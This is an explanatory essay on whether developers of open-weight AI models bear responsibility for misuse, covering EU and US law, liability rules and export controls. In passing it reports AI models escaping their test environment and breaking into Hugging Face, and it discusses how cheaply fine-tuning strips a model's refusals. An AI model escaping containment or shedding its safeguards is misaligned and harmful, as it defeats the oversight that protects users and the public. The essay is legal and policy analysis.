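A developer that publishes weights can no longer watch, filter or stop their use. It cannot have a duty to do the impossible, but it can still be responsible for misuse because it gave up that power knowingly. Similarly, a driver who disconnects the brakes at the top of a hill is responsible for the crash at the bottom, even though the car could not stop. If a developer is at fault, its mistake was publishing the weights.

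Most of the developer's duties fall before the release. It has to find out what the most harmful version of the model could do, weigh this against the benefits, and give the likely victims time to prepare. It also has to consider whether a closed service, a smaller model or a later release would provide most of the benefits with less danger. Since the release is permanent, it should do all this more thoroughly than for a closed service.

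The developer still has a few duties after it publishes the weights, because it can still carry them out. It should accept and investigate reports of flaws, warn users and potential victims, and publish corrected versions. It can help hosts recognise dangerous altered copies of its model. It should not advertise the model for tasks the model does badly, and it should publicly correct any safety result it finds to be wrong. Because the developer made the model, it may understand a newly discovered flaw sooner than anyone else, which gives it a stronger duty to warn people than a bystander would have.

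The opposing view is that when developers give up control of a model, responsibility passes to the people who take it over. Whoever fine-tunes or hosts a model decides what it is for, and may be able to see who uses it and add filters. It seems fair for responsibility to go with those powers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* adds the practical objection that open developers would find it very hard, if not impossible, to meet obligations that made them responsible for downstream use. Such obligations could in effect end open release, along with its benefits for research, privacy and competition.

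This view is right about many downstream actors. If a software firm switches off the filter in a clinic's app to save money, after reading the developer's advice to keep it on, the firm is to blame for any resulting harm. It knew the danger, it could have prevented the harm, and it chose to run the model. Holding the developer responsible for that decision would treat the firm as if it couldn't answer for its own choices.

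But responsibility passes fully only to someone who accepts the duties involved and is able to carry them out. European regulators let a company take over an aircraft's type certificate only if it meets both conditions. A developer that publishes weights gives control to everyone at once, including people who intend harm, without checking anyone. Developers should not be asked to police every use of their models, because that is impossible, but they can test a model before publishing it and withhold it if it is too dangerous.

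### Whether the developer's record makes it more to blame

A developer can be more to blame for a release if its past shows that it knew the risks. Failing to notice a risk one should have noticed is negligent, while knowingly taking a serious risk without a good enough reason is reckless, which is usually worse. If researchers warned a developer after each of its last two releases that criminals were using its models to break into networks, and it then published a more capable model without further tests, it was reckless. A new company that made the same decision without those warnings might only have been negligent.

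The Financial Times reported on the removal of refusals from Llama 3.3 five months before Meta published Muse Spark Open. If a criminal removes Muse Spark Open's refusals and misuses it, Meta will not be able to call the removal unforeseeable. Whether Meta is to blame will depend on what it had reason to believe the model could do without refusals, and on whether the benefits of publishing it justified the risk.

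Meta's misconduct in another business does not make it more to blame for releasing Muse Spark Open, just as a driver's tax fraud does not make the driver more to blame for a crash. Once people know what Meta did before the release, what it knew and what it was trying to achieve, its handling of research on Instagram and teenagers should not change how much they blame it for the release.

The absence of misuse does not prove that a developer was careful. Parfit thinks that blame should not depend on luck, so a would-be murderer who misses is as guilty as one who hits. On this view, if two developers publish equally dangerous models with equally little testing, and criminals happen to use only one of them, the two developers are equally to blame.

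Staff changes make responsibility harder to assign, because the people who received the earlier warnings may have left. The new managers are not to blame for old decisions. But the warnings are usually still in the company's files, and managers who approve a release without reading them could and should have known what was in them.

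## How the law divides responsibility

Some laws that apply to open-weight models set standards for the product, others set standards for the developer's conduct, and the European Union's AI Act does both. The laws also differ on who is responsible after someone modifies the model.

| Law | What it judges | Who answers after a modification |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The model's abilities decide which duties apply, and the duties concern the developer's conduct | The original developer, joined by a modifier only if the change is very large |
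| EU Product Liability Directive | The product | Whoever substantially modified it outside the maker's control, with the maker liable for defects it already had |
| US tort law | The product in design claims, conduct in negligence claims | Often the modifier, but states differ |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's practices | Nobody, unless the modifier is itself a frontier developer |
| US export controls | The item, its destination and who receives it | Whoever exports the item, but published weights are generally exempt |

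### What the EU AI Act requires of developers

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, even if they are based outside the EU or offer it for free. In guidelines on these duties, the European Commission (2025) treats uploading a model to a public repository as putting it on the market, and names the uploader as the provider. The provider of Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open is therefore Meta, rather than Hugging Face, which stores them.

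The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the text as amended up to July 2026, lists a model provider's basic duties. The provider must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must also have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

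Providers that use a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare either kind of documentation if they publish the weights and explain the model's architecture and use. They also do not have to appoint an EU representative if they are based outside the EU. They must still have the copyright policy and publish the data summary, because the weights reveal little about the data used to train the model.

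This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category for models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications). The European Commission can also put a model in the category because of its abilities or reach, even if its training took less. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply even if the model has an open licence, although protecting it from theft achieves little once anyone can download it.

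The category depends on the model rather than the developer's reputation, which fits the hazard claim. But the duties concern conduct, so a company that publishes a systemic-risk model without testing it has broken the law even if the model never harms anyone.

### How the Act applies to Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Muse Glimmer probably qualifies for the exemption, because its weights are public and its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and share the model for free. The remaining doubt is how much computing counts towards its training. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token, so a 30-billion-parameter model would need about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, which is a great deal of text for such a small model. But Meta distilled Glimmer from a larger model, and the Act's recitals, which explain its articles, count the computing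 used to generate artificial training data. It is less clear whether any of the computing used to train the larger model also counts.

Muse Spark Open probably fails to qualify, for two reasons. One is its licence, which lets many developers use the model for free, but apparently not all. Under the guidelines, a licence is not free and open-source if it requires a separate commercial licence for some uses, or extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta has used such terms before. Its Llama 3.2 licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence.

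The guidelines treat safety restrictions more leniently, letting a licence forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety if the ban is proportionate and does not unfairly single out particular groups. A developer can therefore forbid weapons work and keep the exemption, but it loses the exemption if it charges its larger customers.

The other reason is that the model probably carries systemic risk in the Act's sense. Meta gave no figure for training computing in its announcement, but with 42 billion parameters in use for each token, training on about 40 trillion tokens would take the model past the threshold. Meta reported using more than 30 trillion tokens for Llama 4, and any reinforcement learning adds to the total computing. Meta could tell the Commission that the model trails the best closed ones and so lacks the abilities that define the category. If the Commission disagreed,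 the duties would apply from when the model met the threshold.

As Constantin notes, once a model is in this category, its licence makes little difference to the developer's obligations. If regulators used their powers, that would make some difference to outsiders. Meta published Muse Spark Open before its full evaluation report, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand test results that the public has not seen.

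### When a modifier becomes a provider

Most people who fine-tune a model do not take on the provider's duties. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The suggested test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier of a systemic-risk model cannot find or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

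Removing a model's refusals takes nothing like that much. Anthropic's researchers needed about 2,200 hours of chip time, at roughly $2 an hour, to do it to GLM-5.3. If each chip managed 400 trillion useful operations a second, the total was

2,200 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.2 × 10²¹

or about a thousandth of the limit. Spending enough to reach the limit at the same price would cost around $4.6 million. By this measure, the hobbyist who strips a model's refusals and posts the result has not become a provider.

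A limit based on computing works reasonably well for changes that add abilities, since those usually take a lot of training. It works badly for removing safeguards, because some of the most dangerous changes need little computing. The Commission could still argue that such a change significantly alters the systemic risk, because the one-third figure is only indicative and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. But the *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances. A true hobbyist may be outside the Act, since it covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

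The original developer therefore remains responsible for assessing the risk of small changes. The guidelines justify the limit partly because a provider cannot reasonably foresee how a larger modification would alter the risk. By the same reasoning, a provider should foresee many smaller modifications, and a risk assessment that ignored the removal of refusals would be hard to defend. The EU's voluntary code of practice is more explicit, and companies that sign its safety chapter commit to safeguards that can withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model.

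A modifier that passes the limit has to document only its own changes and the data used to make them. If the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too, and the modifier must also test it and reduce the risks.

A developer can try to pass on its responsibility by keeping its model out of the EU. If it clearly rules out any distribution or use of the model there, a company that still builds the model into a product for the European market becomes the provider. The policy accompanying Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* withheld the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people living in the EU and companies based there. But it let Europeans use products containing those models, so it probably fell short of the complete exclusion the guidelines require.

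The firm that builds the clinic's app has its own duties as the provider of an AI system. Stricter rules will apply if the app counts as high-risk because it is part of a regulated medical product, but 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that lawmakers have postponed these rules until August 2028.

### Meta's refusal to sign the code, and enforcement since August 2026

The Commission published the code of practice in July 2025 to make it easier for developers to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral signed it, but Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that Europe was heading down the wrong path on AI, and that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

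Meta must still comply with the Act after refusing the code, but it has to demonstrate compliance some other way, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's and explaining the gaps. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page lists such a report among the documents that companies should submit if they have not signed. These companies may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work, and they cannot cite the code to get a smaller fine.

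This is a sensible use of a developer's conduct as evidence. Meta's refusal gives the regulator a reason to check more for itself, even though the regulator can't tell from the refusal whether Muse Spark Open can help someone make a weapon.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, test a model, and order the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's 2025 revenue was about $200 billion, so its maximum fine would be around $6 billion. Models on the market before August 2025, including Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

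The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A request is not an accusation, but the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer even if it finds nothing else wrong.

The regulator still depends a good deal on what companies choose to disclose. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. The Commission has since opened channels for members of the public, companies that build on models, and people who work with developers to report suspected breaches, as 高 describes.

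In its headline, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) presents blocking a model as one of the main new powers. Blocking is a strong power over a closed service. For Muse Spark Open, it could force Meta to stop distributing the file in the EU, but it would not affect the copies people already have. The threat of a fine is more useful because it can influence the developer before the model is published.

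### Defective products in Europe

Fines under the AI Act do not compensate people harmed by a model. Victims will soon be able to rely on a new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which EU countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that come onto the market after that date. Of all these laws, it comes closest to judging the product apart from its maker, because a victim must show that a defect in the product caused their harm, but not that the maker was careless.

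The directive counts software as a product, which had long been in doubt. Its recitals mention AI systems but not model weights. Weights do nothing until a program runs them, but they are much more like a program than like an e-book, which the directive excludes as information. Courts will probably treat weights as software or as a component of it.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a volunteer's model into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the defect. Muse Spark Open would have difficulty qualifying for the open-source exemption because of its commercial terms. Muse Glimmer is a harder case because Meta charges nothing for it but expects its business to gain from the model's spread. The directive does not specify how indirect a gain can be and still make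 the activity commercial.

Meta released both models before 9 December, so the older 1985 directive may apply to them. Under European product law, however, each car that leaves a factory comes onto the market separately, even if its design is years old. Nobody has yet established whether each new download of a file counts in the same way.

The hospital in the earlier ransomware example could not claim under the new directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use purely for work, or the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work at all. A patient injured because doctors could not open the records could claim, but would have to prove that the model was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect given its reasonably foreseeable use. A model is not obviously defective just because hackers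 find it useful, any more than a crowbar is defective because burglars use it.

If the patient proved a defect, the criminal's involvement would not help the developer much. The directive does not reduce a maker's liability when a third party's act contributed to the harm. This is very different from the rule that a freely chosen criminal act relieves earlier parties of responsibility.

A person who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. Where product-safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee and creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

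The word "foresee" gives developers an incentive not to discuss the removal of a model's refusals in their risk assessments. If an assessment discusses it, the person who removes the refusals may not count as a manufacturer, and the developer remains exposed to liability. Otherwise, the developer can more easily blame the modifier. Courts can avoid rewarding ignorance by holding that a model whose refusals can be removed in ten minutes was defective when it was released, whoever removed them.

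Makers can normally escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale, unless it comes from software, updates or modifications under their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. "Control" includes authorising or consenting to what others do to the product. Meta openly invites developers to fine-tune Muse Spark Open, but under the directive's recitals, merely making it possible to connect a product to other components does not count as consent. General permission to modify a model may likewise not count as consent to every modification.

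The maker also counts as having control if it can supply updates. A developer can publish a corrected file years after release, so a court may expect it to. But it would be odd to hold the developer liable because a criminal refused to install the correction.

The directive also helps victims obtain evidence. A court can order a developer to disclose relevant documents if the victim has a plausible case, and can presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. It can make a similar presumption when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules would let a judge see failed tests and abandoned safeguards that can't be found in the weights.

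The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for cases that depend on a developer's carelessness. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so victims have to rely on each country's ordinary law of negligence.

### Defects, alterations and crimes in American tort law

In the United States, people seeking compensation mostly rely on tort law, which judges in each state have developed case by case. No court is known to have ruled on whether a developer is liable when someone downloads its weights and misuses them. Lawyers therefore have to reason from cases about machines, fertiliser, guns and websites.

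A victim could claim that the model had a defective design. In many states, this means showing that the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by using a reasonable alternative design, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The alternative might be filtering the training data, as Moonshot did with cyberattack material. The victim would need to show that this would have prevented the harm without making the model unacceptably less useful. More refusal training would be a poor candidate because refusals are so cheap to remove.

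American courts are divided on whether software is a product at all. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her teenage son, who had talked at length with a chatbot, took his own life. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design. The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as a component supplier, because the mother had alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its AI into the app. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury or appeal court considered these questions.

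The component rule in *Garcia* would usually favour the developer of an open-weight model. A supplier is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in designing it into the finished product. Meta takes no part in building most of the apps that use its models. If a clinic's app gave a wrong dose because the app builder had connected it to the wrong database, the builder would be responsible. Meta's position would be weaker if its engineers had helped to build the app.

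New York courts have decided cases about people who remove safeguards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine to make it work faster, and a worker's hand was caught in the machine. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer had no duty to design a machine that nobody could alter, even though it knew this customer altered its machines. A developer would cite this decision if someone stripped the refusals from its model.

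But the same court qualified the rule twice. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), it held that a manufacturer might be liable if it had designed the product to be usable without its safety device. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder without its guard, it held that a manufacturer may have to warn people about dangerous alterations even when it is not liable for the design. An open-weight model is much easier to alter than a moulding machine, and its developer intends people to alter it. Other states give more weight to whether the alteration was foreseeable, and with 3,500 alterations already posted publicly, further ones are clearly foreseeable.

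A victim of deliberate misuse faces another obstacle, because courts often treat an intentional crime as a "superseding cause" that relieves anyone who acted earlier of liability. The usual exception is when the earlier act was careless because such a crime was likely.

In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), the owner of the World Trade Center sued companies whose fertiliser had allegedly been used in the 1993 bomb, arguing that they could have made it less explosive. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, reasoning that the bombers had deliberately turned a useful product into something else and that the makers had no duty to guard against that. Fertiliser is a good comparison for a general-purpose model because it has great legitimate value and needs some work before it is dangerous.

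By contrast, in litigation over the 11 September 2001 attacks, a federal judge let claims go ahead against Boeing over cockpit doors that hijackers could open. Hijacking was a known danger that a stronger door was supposed to prevent. A developer whose own tests had shown that its model could break into hospital networks would look more like Boeing than like a fertiliser maker.

A company may not be liable for a crime committed with its product, even if the crime was foreseeable. New York's highest court held in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) that gun makers owed no general duty of care to people shot with illegally obtained guns. The court was reluctant to make companies liable to an almost unlimited number of people for the acts of criminals the companies did not control, and most of the victims could not show which company's gun had been used. Victims of crimes committed with open-weight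 models may also be unable to show which company's model was used, since running a downloaded model leaves no record with its developer.

### What the Supreme Court's cases suggest

A victim might argue instead that the developer aided and abetted the crime. Two unanimous US Supreme Court decisions make this difficult, although neither concerned AI.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group use their services. The companies knew that Islamic State supporters were among their users. The US Supreme Court held that the companies had not knowingly given substantial help to the attack, because they had offered the same services to everybody and had not deliberately taken part.

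In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico alleged that American gun makers had aided dealers who illegally sold guns that ended up with drug cartels. The US Supreme Court found that Mexico had not described a plausible case of aiding and abetting. Mexico had not identified particular criminal sales that the makers had helped with, and it was not enough to allege that the makers knew about some bad dealers and kept supplying them.

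Like Twitter and the gun makers, a developer that publishes weights for everyone usually does not know who the criminal is or want the crime to happen. Its legal position would be different if it advertised a model to ransomware gangs or helped one fine-tune it.

Both decisions interpreted particular federal statutes and concerned knowingly assisting someone else's wrong, so they should not be read as a general immunity. A court could accept that a developer had not aided a crime and still find it negligent for publishing an untested model. AI developers also have no equivalent of the 2005 federal law that protects gun makers from most lawsuits over the criminal use of their products.

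### California's two approaches

California has tried to regulate developers before any harm occurs. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up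 to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 regulates the developer's practices. It sets no limit on how dangerous a published model may be, and it gives victims no new right to compensation. A company could comply fully and still publish weights that help people attack hospitals, as long as it assessed the danger and described it honestly. Even then, the law could help a victim, because the company's own framework and reports could help show that it had been careless.

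The rules for new frontier models may not cover Muse Spark Open. By the same rule of thumb as before, its training would have had to use about 400 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. But the law also counts reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning, so an outsider cannot tell from the model's size whether the rules cover it.

The year before, Newsom vetoed a much more demanding bill, SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives" posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. Derivatives included copies that other people had fine-tuned. Someone who modified a model would have counted as its developer only if they spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning that used at least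 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Removing a model's refusals costs a few thousand dollars, so the original developer would have had to take that possibility into account.

The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Supporters of open weights objected that developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. The legislature narrowed the requirement to models and derivatives that the developer controls, which made compliance possible but left published copies uncovered.

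In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. His objection has some force for a company that sells a customer-service chatbot, but less for a developer that publishes weights, because that developer cannot know in what settings people, including criminals, will use the model.

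### Export controls

Export controls restrict who may receive an item and where it may go. They could stop an American company from sending unpublished weights to a foreign laboratory, but American rules generally exempt software and technology published without limits on further distribution. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration abandoned that May, would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but not published weights.

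The government used these powers on a closed service in 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

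If those models had been open-weight, the same order would have achieved almost nothing. Khawam argues that controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. One is before publication, while the developer has the only copies. Another is the supply of advanced chips. Restricting it makes it harder to train a rival model or run a very large one for many users, but does little against a criminal who needs only two desktop computers.

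These controls also stop at national borders. An American restriction on publishing would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai, and an American hacker could still download their models.

### Whether developers should pay for misuse

Supporters of liability argue that a developer who never pays for the harm from its releases will take too few precautions. The developer chooses whether to test, knows the most about the results and decides whether to release the weights, which nobody can reverse. It is often the only party a victim can find. A criminal who misuses the model may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, and the hobbyist who removed the model's refusals may be known only by a username.

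Opponents reply that developers of open-weight models could not bear the cost of liability. These developers give up control of the model and often earn nothing from downloads, so they can neither prevent misuse nor charge enough to insure against it. Opponents predict that large companies would keep their models closed, and that universities and small firms would stop publishing theirs. Victims would gain little if criminals switched to models from developers outside the court's reach.

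Both sides are partly right, and much depends on the type of liability. Suppose a release has a 1 percent chance of leading to an attack that costs $1 billion, an expected loss of $10 million. Careful testing and the resulting changes would cost $2 million and halve that chance. The developer expects to gain $3 million from the release, and everyone else would gain $50 million.

| Rule | Developer's result without testing | Developer's result with testing | What the developer does |
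|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Gains $3 million | Gains $1 million | Publishes without testing |
| Liability only for carelessness | Loses $7 million | Gains $1 million | Tests and publishes |
| Liability for all misuse | Loses $7 million | Loses $4 million | Does not publish |

Making the developer pay only for carelessness leads it to do the testing and still release the model, whereas making it pay for all misuse prevents a release whose benefits would have far outweighed its harm. American judges already use similar reasoning in negligence cases when they ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

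The example assumes that courts can recognise careful testing. They may misjudge it, and a developer that fears a wrong verdict may withhold a good model. Clear duties would reduce that fear. A developer could then have a strong defence if it had run a worst-case test, published the results and warned likely victims, but no defence if it had skipped the test. The AI Act and SB 53 have begun to define such duties, although neither was written to settle private lawsuits.

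Common duties would also address the problem that one company can freely publish, with very little evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), which describes this problem, proposes making openness depend on demonstrated safety, with stricter conditions for more capable models.

Liability for carelessness leaves some victims with nothing. If a careful developer's model contributes to a $1 billion attack, the developer owes no compensation and the criminal probably cannot pay. The United States faced a similar problem with vaccines, which are valuable but occasionally injure people. In the 1980s it set up a fund that pays victims out of a small tax on each dose. A free download has no price to tax, but a government could collect the money from large developers or the companies that host their models.

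A fund would also help when nobody can tell which model a criminal used. Ukrainian investigators could identify the model that the LameHug malware used because the malware sent its requests to a copy on Hugging Face. If the attackers had run the model on their own machines, the victims might never have known whom to sue.
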